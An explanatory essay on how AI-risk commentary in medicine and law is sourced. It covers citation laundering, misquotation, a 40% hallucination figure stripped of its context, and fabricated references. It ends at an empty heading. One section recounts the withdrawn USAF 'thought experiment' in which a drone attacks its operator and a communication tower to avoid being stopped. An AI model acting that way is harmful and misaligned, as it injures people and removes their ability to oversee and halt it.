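# The quality of commentary on AI risk in medicine, law and finance, and its path into AI training data

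## What the applied literature on AI risk consists of

The applied literature on AI risk is writing by doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals about how artificial intelligence goes wrong in their work. It appears mostly in each profession's journals. Its subjects include wrong medical advice, court filings that cite non-existent cases, and lending models that treat some groups of applicants worse than others. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

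The applied literature on AI risk has grown very fast. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports a search of PubMed, the main public index of biomedical publications, for work on language models in health care. The search found 52 records for the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 for the second quarter of 2026. Professionals use this writing to decide what to guard against, and AI developers train new models on published text of this kind, so a weak claim in a journal can reach people through either professionals or AI models.

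### Kinds of document

Primary evidence documents an AI failure first-hand. It may be a court record, an official investigation, an incident report, or a study in which researchers put questions to a model and scored the answers. Secondary literature reports or interprets such evidence. The same document can be both. For example, a doctor's letter about a chatbot error she witnessed is primary evidence for that error and secondary literature for everything else she mentions.

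Letters to the editor are the shortest secondary texts, and often respond to something the journal has printed. A letter can correct a mistake or record one observation, but it cannot show how often something happens. Editorials, commentaries and position papers argue a view. In *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, Bernstein, Ramsamooj and colleagues (2025) sorted papers by type and put in this class those that gave an opinion without performing any study or statistical analysis. Such a piece can establish that informed people consider a risk plausible and explain why. Any frequency it gives comes from another source, which a careful reader has to check.

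A narrative review surveys a topic without stated rules for which articles to include. It is a good introduction to a subject, but readers can't tell what the author missed or left out. The phrase "many studies show" may therefore refer only to several studies the author remembered.

A systematic review reports how its studies were found and selected, so another team can repeat the search and check the selection. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* searched five databases, retrieved 25,156 records and included only original research that tested at least one language model and reported a quantitative outcome. Such a review can show what a defined set of studies had found by a certain date, but it cannot correct weaknesses in those studies. This one was published in August 2026 from a search run in January 2025, so it does not cover studies that appeared in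 between.

Calling a paper a systematic review guarantees little about its quality. For *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in patient care (diagnosis and treatment)* (2023), Garg, Urs and colleagues registered a protocol, searched four databases and followed the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews. They included 118 publications, of which 33 were original articles and the rest were commentaries, reviews and letters. They used ChatGPT to help summarise each one, compiled the summaries into a single file and then asked another chatbot, ChatPDF, their questions about that file. They did not assess the quality of the publications. Methodologists rate reviews with checklists such as AMSTAR-2 because of cases like this.

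An umbrella review is a review of other reviews. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* searched two databases for systematic reviews on those three groups of illness. An umbrella review gives readers a quick view of a wide field, but it is two steps removed from the primary evidence. A study that appears in several reviews can be counted more than once, and a mistake in a review carries over into the umbrella review unless someone checks the original study.

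Most of the figures below come from bibliometric studies, which count publications by type, date or topic. These studies can show what a literature consists of, but not whether its claims are true.

### How a language model learns, and how it fails

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters; GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had 175 billion. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, the training corpus. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually follows more probable, lowering the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the whole corpus. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of phrasing, along with errors in the text, because pretraining rewards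 likely continuations and doesn't separately test whether they are true. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model further with example answers, human ratings and automatically scored tasks until it behaves as an assistant. Many products also use retrieval, in which the system looks up documents while answering, without changing the parameters. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Rise of ChatGPT in Medical Research* (Barrington, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports a common criticism that ChatGPT is meant to produce text that sounds human, and not necessarily correct answers. This criticism fits pretraining fairly well, but it fits post-training less well because developers can reward correct answers directly at that stage.

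Five failure modes recur in this literature. The most familiar is the invention of facts, usually called "hallucination", which includes references to works that do not exist. Bias means that a model reproduces prejudices or gaps in its training text. Overconfidence means that a model's wrong answers are worded as firmly as its right ones. Knowledge becomes outdated because the training text ends on some date. Privacy leaks cover both confidential details that users type into a chatbot, which the company may store, and personal information that a model repeats from its training text.

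The risks listed in this literature have barely changed in three years. *ChatGPT-related research in medical education* (Liu and Huang, 2026) opens with accuracy, hallucination, bias and privacy, much as the articles of 2023 did. Some of the details are now out of date. Many of the influential papers that Bernstein and colleagues read complained that ChatGPT's training data stopped in 2021, which is a fair criticism of the early product but a poor description of a system that searches the web. Papers also discuss limitations much more often than they measure them. Of the 43 medical papers in that set, 38 discussed ChatGPT's limitations and 21 evaluated its medical reasoning numerically.

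### The first counts, from 2023

Gödde, Nöhl and colleagues (2023), in *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT*, collected the PubMed articles on ChatGPT from its first four months, December 2022 to March 2023. They could use 160. Of these, 128, or 80%, contained no empirical data. Editorials and letters accounted for 77 and essays or commentaries for another 43. (The paper's own arithmetic is a little untidy: it gives 32 empirical articles, but the qualitative, quantitative and mixed-methods ones add up to 28.)

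The same team found that 19 of the 160 articles, about 12%, were written at least partly with ChatGPT. They describe no method for detecting undisclosed use, so the true share may well be higher. Because they excluded 11 papers written with ChatGPT on other subjects, the 12% applies to early articles about ChatGPT, not to medical publishing in general.

Two other counts from that year had broadly similar results. Barrington and colleagues searched four databases and kept 267 peer-reviewed articles, all from 2023. Their criteria admitted only what they called "primary literature", but about two thirds of the articles were letters, editorials and commentaries. *ChatGPT Surpasses 1000 Publications on PubMed*, an editorial by Temsah, Altamimi and colleagues (2023), describes the results of a PubMed search for "ChatGPT" on 10 August 2023, when they reached 1,000. A third were editorials, comments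 or letters, and one was a randomised trial.

The 80% and 33% figures are not directly comparable because they were counted differently. Gödde and colleagues read the articles and counted everything without data, while Temsah and colleagues applied PubMed's own filters for three document types. Those filters missed narrative reviews and essays under any other label, so the remaining two thirds were not all research, and 33% is better treated as a minimum for the secondary literature than as an estimate of it. Some of the difference may reflect a real fall over the few months between the two counts, since studies had begun to come out by August.

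### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer counts mostly measure how much of the research tests a model under conditions close to practice. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature Medicine*, used language models to help find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The remaining studies used simulated scenarios (1,857) or exam-style tasks (1,704). Studies are no longer in short supply, but there is still little evidence about systems at work in a clinic, where most of the risks in the commentaries would have to show up.

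Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 11,628 records, including reviews and commentaries. They classed 296 of them (2.5%) as randomised, controlled or prospective, including 84 randomised trials. The other 97.5% include benchmark tests and comparisons between models as well as opinion. These shares are not comparable with the 80% from 2023. The 2.5% may be slightly low, because it depends on PubMed's indexers having labelled each study correctly. Among records that mention safety guardrails, only 0.7% were randomised, controlled or prospective.

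The best recent figures on writing specifically about ethics and risk come from medical education. *Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence*, a scoping review (a survey of which publications exist on a question), covers January 2018 to October 2023. It classed more articles as reviews (37%) than as empirical studies (29%), and the rest as editorials (28%) or theoretical (6%). *The ethical challenges in the integration of artificial intelligence*, which runs to 2024, counted 16 ordinary articles, 15 reviews and 7 viewpoints. *Mapping artificial intelligence in problem-based and case-based medical education*, which covers a teaching application as a whole and not only its ethics, counted 527 articles and 83 reviews among 735 publications. The comparison is rough, because "article" is a database label and a publication with that label may contain no data, but it suggests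 that writing about risk relies more on secondary text than writing about uses does.

Secondary texts also draw a large share of the citations. Bernstein and colleagues examined the 100 most-cited papers on language models in any field as of March 2024. Half were narrative reviews (23), opinion pieces (16) or theoretical papers (11), and only 4 were systematic reviews. In *Mapping the generative era*, Peng, Tuo and colleagues (2026) counted 2,226 health papers, excluding editorials and letters. The most cited was still a review, with 2,129 citations. A study comparing physicians' and a chatbot's answers to patients came second, with 1,466.

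Nearly all of this is about medicine. Of the hundred papers Bernstein and colleagues examined, two were on government and law and four were on business and economics, too few to estimate proportions for either group. The medical figures can't safely be applied to law and finance, because legal scholarship on any subject is largely argument, and much of the primary evidence in both fields is in court records and regulators' files, which a count of journal articles leaves out.

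### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

Computer science has had a related problem with volume. Much AI research first appears on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. In 2025 arXiv's computer science section began to require proof that review articles and position papers had already passed peer review. Moderators will probably reject submissions without it. 404 Media, which corrected its story after first describing the rule too broadly, reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that arXiv blamed language models for making such papers quick to produce. The Decoder adds that review articles and position papers had once been rare and of high quality, and that the change was meant to relieve volunteer moderators. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who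 submit unchecked model output, such as references to non-existent papers, also risk a year's suspension.

The rule is good evidence that moderators could no longer cope, but weaker evidence of how many reviews were machine-written, because neither account of the rule includes a count. It also doesn't solve the problem in the professional literature, where journal editors have already accepted the editorials and reviews in question.

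### The case for early commentary

Barrington and colleagues defend the many early opinion pieces. They argue that ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application within months, that its benefits and dangers for medicine urgently needed discussion, and that commentary "initially outpaced the ability to perform observational and controlled studies". On this view, the editorials gave researchers an agenda to work through.

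Publication times support them. Publication took 16 days on average in the cases where Gödde and colleagues could establish the time, whereas a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to print. Some of the early questions also needed no experiment. The World Association of Medical Editors could decide by argument alone that a chatbot may not be listed as an author, because the question is one of responsibility.

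However, this defence only justifies raising a question before there is data, not stating a rate or describing a failure as established. Publication counts also don't show whether researchers took their questions from the editorials or would have tested the same things anyway. And the defence no longer applies to someone writing a review in 2026, who has thousands of studies to draw on. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 65% of the reviews for which they could date the model concerned a family that its developer had stopped updating. Only about a quarter of reviews named a model in the title or abstract, so the figure may not hold for the rest. The figure for randomised trials was only slightly lower, at 62%, but a trial's design has to be fixed years ahead, while a review's text can be changed until the week it goes to press.

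## How repeated citation gives a claim authority

Citation laundering is repeated citation that makes a weak or unsupported claim look established, even if nobody has collected new data. It can happen without dishonesty when one author trusts a review, later authors trust them both, and nobody rereads the original study. The most detailed maps of this process come from research on a muscle disease and on irrigation, so applying their findings to writing about AI risk is an inference.

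### Greenberg's citation network

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind a single medical belief about β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many papers stated that β amyloid is also produced by muscle fibres, and injures them, in patients with a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg searched PubMed and found 242 papers with a statement on the subject. He recorded which papers each one cited for its statement, 675 citations in all, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also noted which papers had experimental data on the claim.

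A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper to another. Greenberg's network contained 220,553 paths that supported the belief and 28 that were critical of it. Only ten papers at the end of these paths had relevant primary data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands.

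Greenberg named three distortions that sustained the belief. One was citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to primary data, 94% went to the four supportive papers. The laboratory behind those four had also written two of the neglected papers, so loyalty to a laboratory doesn't explain the bias. After publishing one of those two, the laboratory never cited it again, although it cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times.

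Amplification is the spread of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive citation paths grew 777-fold. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random.

Invention means creating a fact through citation, and it takes several forms:

- In citation transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a fact. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage.
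- A dead end citation leads to a paper with nothing on the claim. Nine of the 37 citations about the timing of the deposits were of this kind.
- In citation diversion, an author cites real content but changes its meaning. One study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirmation, and over ten years their citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

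To see how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that made the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. He identified authorities with a method similar to the one search engines use to find important web pages. None of the six neglected papers ranked as an authority in the real network, but five did in the simulated one.

Because Greenberg did no experiments on muscle, his work shows that the belief was poorly founded, not that it was false. He also chose this belief for its importance to patients rather than at random, so his percentages may not be typical of medicine.

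### Why paths multiply

A small invented example shows how a network reaches such numbers. Suppose that one study measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Three reviews cite the study, and nine commentaries each cite all three reviews. Three paths run directly from a review to the study, and 9 × 3 = 27 run from a commentary through a review to the study. That makes 30 citation paths to one dataset. (Counting the 27 short paths that stop at a review as well gives 57.)

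If nine more articles then each cite all nine commentaries, they add 81 citations but 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 paths to the study, bringing the total to 273 paths. Each new layer of articles multiplies the paths, which is how Greenberg's supportive paths could grow a hundred times faster than the citations. A high path count therefore reflects the number of layers in a literature more than the evidence underneath.

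Someone who reads only one of the commentaries sees three references and may take them for three independent findings, although all three are reviews that rely on the same study. If the study was wrong, all three reviews are wrong. If only one review misread the study, a reader could notice the disagreement by comparing them, but most readers won't open them.

### The irrigation statistics

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's approach to a much larger literature. They traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. They searched the full text of publications for each figure and recorded the sentence containing it and any source cited there. They then added each cited source to the collection and examined it in the same way, which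 gave them 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024.

The team sorted the documents into four main groups. Some produced data for the figure, some cited another document for it, and some stated it with neither data nor a source. Documents in the fourth group did not contain the figure, although other authors had cited them for it. The team then followed each citation chain to its final document to see whether it reached any data.

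The paper's main result is that 60–80% of citation paths lead to no supporting data. For the crop figure, about 40% of paths ended in documents that did not contain it, and another 40% in documents that stated it without data or a source. For the water figure, the two shares were about 30% each. A further 11% of paths ended in documents that the team couldn't obtain. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support had original data. A 2014 United Nations report was cited at least six times for the 40% crop figure, which it does not contain.

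The 60–80% figure is less exact than it looks. The formula in the paper's methods counts documents rather than paths. It gives the share of documents in the network that have at least one chain leading to a given kind of ending. An article that cites a dead end therefore counts towards the dead ends even if it also cites a good dataset, and an article whose chains reach both kinds of bad ending counts twice in the sum. The 1.5% figure does not depend on this formula and supports the same general conclusion.

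The team also found that in 9% of paths, authors dropped the qualification from a figure, such as by changing "approximately 70%" to "70%". But in about 8%, they added a qualification that the cited source lacked.

The team also recalculated both shares from the available datasets and models. Using wheat and maize as test crops, they found that irrigation could account for 18% to 50% of production. Its share of water withdrawals could be 45% to 90%. The familiar figures of 40% and 70% fall within these ranges. Repeated citation had made them look precise and settled, but a claim with a poor citation trail can still be roughly right.

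### How often references fail to support a claim

Greenberg and Puy's team studied a few hand-picked claims. Studies of quotation errors cover more ground, because the researchers take references from many published articles, open the sources and judge whether each supports the sentence attached to it. A quotation error is a reference to a real source that does not support the claim. (Fabricated references, which lead to no source at all, are a separate problem.)

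Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one serious case, authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor case, authors referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, which credit a finding to an article that had only cited it, and which made up 5.3% of quotations in the studies that counted them.

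The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not improve over that period. It varied greatly between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a serious error rate anywhere between 2% and 26%. The average may be slightly low, because 22 of the studies reported only how many references they had checked, so Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations. Those studies had a total error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest.

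In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the article that contained them, and only 5% to be negligible.

The main limitation in applying these findings to AI risk is that most of the studies examined original research articles and rarely looked at reviews or editorials, which make up much of the applied literature. The error rate in reviews and editorials could be higher or lower. Of the 16 studies that looked for a link between the number of references and the error rate, 14 found none, so long reference lists are not an obvious reason to expect a higher rate.

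### How errors compound

If a proportion e of citations is seriously wrong, a claim has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of surviving n steps intact. At an error rate of 8% per step, about 78% of claims would survive three steps (0.92³ ≈ 0.78). At 2%, 94% would survive, and at 26%, only 41% would. The formula holds only if errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

The assumption of independence is probably false. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) uses an automated measure to assess how faithfully authors report earlier findings across 13 million pairs of sentences. It reports a "telephone effect". When a paper reports an earlier finding unfaithfully, later papers that cite both that paper and the original depart even further from the original. An author who lists the original study among the references therefore may not have taken the claim from it.

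If errors cluster in this way, more claims may survive intact than the simple formula suggests. The 8% is an average over all citations, so if the rate is higher for claims that are already distorted, it must be lower for claims that are still accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of citations to an already distorted claim introduce another serious error. With the average held at 8%, about 82% of claims would then survive three steps instead of 78%. The distorted claims would be worse, though, because more of the errors would fall on them. Clustering also makes agreement between articles less informative, because nine commentaries that agree may all be repeating one review's misreading.

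It is harder to judge how often claims are repaired. Any author can go back to the original study and correct a claim, and some surely do. In Greenberg's network this hardly happened in 12 years, and authors left out the contrary data instead of rebutting it. The 8% of irrigation paths that gained a qualification look more like repair, but those authors had no new data and may just have preferred cautious wording. Without a measured repair rate, the 78% only illustrates how quickly modest error rates can add up, and can't be used as an estimate of how many published claims about AI are sound.

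### Where a 40% hallucination rate came from

*Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026), an umbrella review of 42 systematic reviews, cites one review's estimate that 40% of discharge summaries written by AI contain hallucinations. Discharge summaries tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. The figure could be used widely, and it can be traced back to its data.

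They cite Tangsrivimol, Darzidehkalani and colleagues' *Benefits, limits, and risks of ChatGPT in medicine*, a 2025 review that Yarar's team rated critically low in quality. The review contains no estimate of its own. Tangsrivimol's team write that "studies reveal" hallucinations in 40% of AI-generated summaries, but credit the figure to a single study.

That study is *Large language models can support generation of standardized discharge summaries* (2024), by Schwieger, Angst and colleagues. They took 20 inpatient summaries written by junior doctors at one psychiatric hospital and had ChatGPT-4 write versions from the same patients' notes, using a standardised prompt. Eight psychiatrists rated both versions without knowing which was which. Hallucinations appeared in 40% of the ChatGPT versions. The table compares what readers learn about that result from each publication.

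| Detail | Schwieger and colleagues | Tangsrivimol and colleagues | Yarar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Sample | 20 summaries | Missing | Missing |
| Setting | Psychiatric inpatients, one hospital | Missing | Missing |
| System | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT, no version in the text | "AI" |
| Hallucinations judged highly relevant clinically | 37.5% | 37.5% | Missing |
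| Summaries with minor content mistakes | 30% for AI, 10% for doctors | 30% for AI, 10% for doctors | Missing |
| Tense | Past | Past | Present |

The most serious omission is the sample size. The 40% figure represents eight of 20 summaries, and the 37.5% figure represents three of those eight. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample of that hospital's patients, a 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure would run from about 22% to 61%. The change of tense also matters because it presents a past result for one version of ChatGPT as a current fact about AI.

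A fact-checker who compared each publication only with the one it cites might find little wrong, because the 40% figure is correct at every step. Yarar's team did cite a review for someone else's finding, which many quotation studies would count as a secondary quotation, and "estimated" poorly describes what that review did. But neither step looks like a serious misquotation of the kind counted in the 8%. Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that dividing quotations into correct and incorrect can miss subtle changes of meaning. A claim can pass such a check at every step and still reach its last reader without the details needed to judge it.

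The 40% and the accompanying 37.5% both match Schwieger's study exactly, but a reader could easily mistake the 40% for a rounded-down 42% from another study. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2024) tested two models on 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. They found hallucinations in 42% of summaries by GPT-4 and 64% of those by the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Tangsrivimol's team do not list this study among their references.

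The emergency study also shows how much the word "hallucination" can cover. Williams and colleagues counted anything in a summary that was missing from the doctor's original note. The most common type with GPT-4, in 15 cases, was filling in text that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' identities, a problem that would not arise with an ordinary record. In 11 cases the model described specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. It also added advice on when to return to hospital (seven cases) and other follow-up instructions (three). The researchers considered such additions often appropriate for the patient, but their protocol counted them as hallucinations. When they excluded the filled-in text and the added advice, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

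Authors can repeat a figure and keep its qualifiers. In a few sentences, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspective article by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), gives the results of the emergency study with the sample size, the setting and both models' names, and lists examples of the errors, including the blacked-out text. One of its authors also worked on the review by Tangsrivimol's team, so the difference probably has more to do with how each article was put together than with what its authors knew.

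By the time the umbrella review appeared in May 2026, the evidence had also changed with tests of newer systems. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a test from April 2025 on 292 pairs of summaries from several departments of a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians, who did not know which summaries were AI-generated, rated the AI versions as less complete than the doctors' but similarly correct. Both reviewers trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's version in 95.5%. In a trial of another tool at Stanford, doctors reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Neither result gives a rate that could replace the 40%, because the Dutch team scored correctness on a five-point scale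 and the Stanford finding comes from doctors' feedback.

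## References and examples that lead to no source

The 40% hallucination rate led back, in two steps, to a real study of 20 discharge summaries. Other claims about AI failures lead to nothing. Someone who tries to trace one may run into any of four problems:

- The author gives no reference. The example may be true, but readers have to find the evidence themselves.
- The author gives a fabricated reference, which names a work that does not exist.
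- The author cites a real work that does not contain the example, or that describes something different.
- The story began as a hypothetical case, and a later author retold it as an event.

An example is untraceable if a search for primary evidence finds none, but it may still be true. The four problems need different checks. A database search can expose a fabricated reference in minutes, but a reader has to open a real work to discover that it doesn't contain the example. A hypothetical retold as an event usually takes the longest to uncover, because someone has to trace the story back to its first telling.

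A popular story about wolves shows how a real source can fail to support an example. A 2017 blog post, citing a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, described a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern points out that those researchers "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to test whether people would notice the fault. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a medical review, calls the story a "classic example" without mentioning that the failure was deliberate. The review had little need for the story, because the same paragraph gives examples from medical studies, including an algorithm that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

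### The neural network that learned the weather

In the usual version of this story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on pictures it had not seen, then failed on a new batch. Someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A model really can rely on an accidental feature of its training data.

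Gwern collected versions of the story going back to the early 1990s, and they differ in almost every detail. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some versions the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, and in others it is the reverse. No version leads to a study. Authors who give a source usually cite a recent retelling that gives no source of its own.

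The earliest printed version of the story that Gwern found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". (Connectionism is an older name for neural network research.) A book that Hubert Dreyfus published that year has almost the same passage but leaves out the words "the legend of", as the blogger jefftk noted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

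Two possible origins of the tank story go back further. Laveen Kanal, an engineer, recalled in 1991 that his team had built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63, and that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. His 1964 paper with Randall mentions no failure. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in a 2013 email that the story came from him. He said that about 50 years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

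Gwern argues that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's work, that secrecy kept Kanal's team from publishing more about it, and that people came to repeat the question as fact. This is plausible but partly guesswork. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and he was recalling the meeting after the story had become famous. Nobody has found a written version from the decades in between, although one man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Gwern concludes that the failure probably never happened, mainly because years of searching have turned up no source. For such a famous story, that is fairly good evidence, but not proof.

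The story still reaches professionals as fact. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* presents it to doctors as a "classic and often-cited example", with a reference attached. *Incident 29* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the story as "potentially apocryphal" but still lists the US government as both the alleged developer and the alleged victim. One of the reports filed under it is Gwern's essay arguing that the incident probably never happened.

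### The drone that turned on its operator

The origin of a newer military story became known within days. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised a conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. A passage of the summary, which Willison (2023) copied on 1 June, described a "simulated test" of a drone whose task was to destroy missile sites, with a human giving final approval. In this account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who was withholding approval.

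Hamilton himself had described this as a real event. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, he said that "we trained the system" not to kill the operator, and that the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson replied that this was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (C4ISRNET, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. The British fact-checkers Full Fact could not establish where outside the military it came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023), so the earliest known source is the talk.

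Full Fact also couldn't verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying this one. But the story depended on Hamilton's account, which he withdrew. He still considered the scenario "a plausible outcome", so an author could fairly cite him for that opinion, but not as evidence that it happened.

People who see only an article's title in a reference list may miss a correction to its text. The War Zone, a defence news site, added Hamilton's correction to an article, but the headline, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, still gives the version he withdrew.

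### The Lancet audit of fabricated references

Fabricated references are easier to count than untraceable examples, because researchers can search for the work each one names. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the largest such count in medicine as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz began the project after an AI tool inserted a non-existent source into one of his manuscripts and the journal queried it, according to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026).

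The audit covered open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports a total of 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that identifies a single record in the PubMed index.

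CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and measured how closely the record's text matched the printed reference. The program then filtered the mismatches to remove false alarms and searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained the work, and as an ordinary reference error if the work existed under a different identifier.

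The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Its precision was 91%, so if that rate holds for the full set, about 360 of those references were not fabricated. The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program caught. The program also skipped 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. Fabrication could be more common among these, since a work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own.

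Most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In one 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The fabricated ones matched the article's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. The audit team could not determine who or what had produced the references, but named paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes.

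Reviews had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. These figures appear to count papers with at least one fabricated reference, because the overall rate of such papers, 11.4 per 10,000, falls plausibly between them. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, so they would be more likely to contain a fabricated reference even if the risk per reference were the same. The higher rate is a reason to check reviews, but it doesn't show that their authors are more careless.

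News reports also mixed up two measures of the increase. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, the twelvefold rise in the headlines. Both Bove and Retraction Watch, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, give the twelvefold figure and then illustrate it with the shares of affected papers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports the two measures separately.

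### Fabrication compared with misquotation

Of the 97.1 million references checked in the audit, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. In the studies of quotation errors, about one quotation in 12 was seriously wrong. On these figures, serious misquotation is roughly 1,900 times as common as fabrication. The audit's average includes 2023, when fabrication was rarer, but the rate in early 2026 was still only about one in 6,900.

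Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. They measured the share of titles that they couldn't match to any known work, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT to allow for ordinary errors. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% in PubMed Central, about 20 times the Topaz team's rate for late 2025. It was 1.91% in SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. Projecting the trend to the end of 2025, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for that year.

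Part of the gap probably comes from references without PubMed identifiers, which only Zhao and colleagues counted. They also attribute any increase in unmatched titles to language models, so a growing share of obscure but real sources would inflate their estimate. They consider their figures a lower bound because their matching tolerated misspellings. Even at a fabrication rate of 0.27%, serious misquotation would be about 30 times as common.

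An audit's errors can outnumber the fabrications it finds. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. He rechecked the result after a reader's question. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the citations his first program had flagged was fabricated. That program read references from PDF files, where it often ran identifiers together with the text that followed, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

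### A review with 25 placeholder studies

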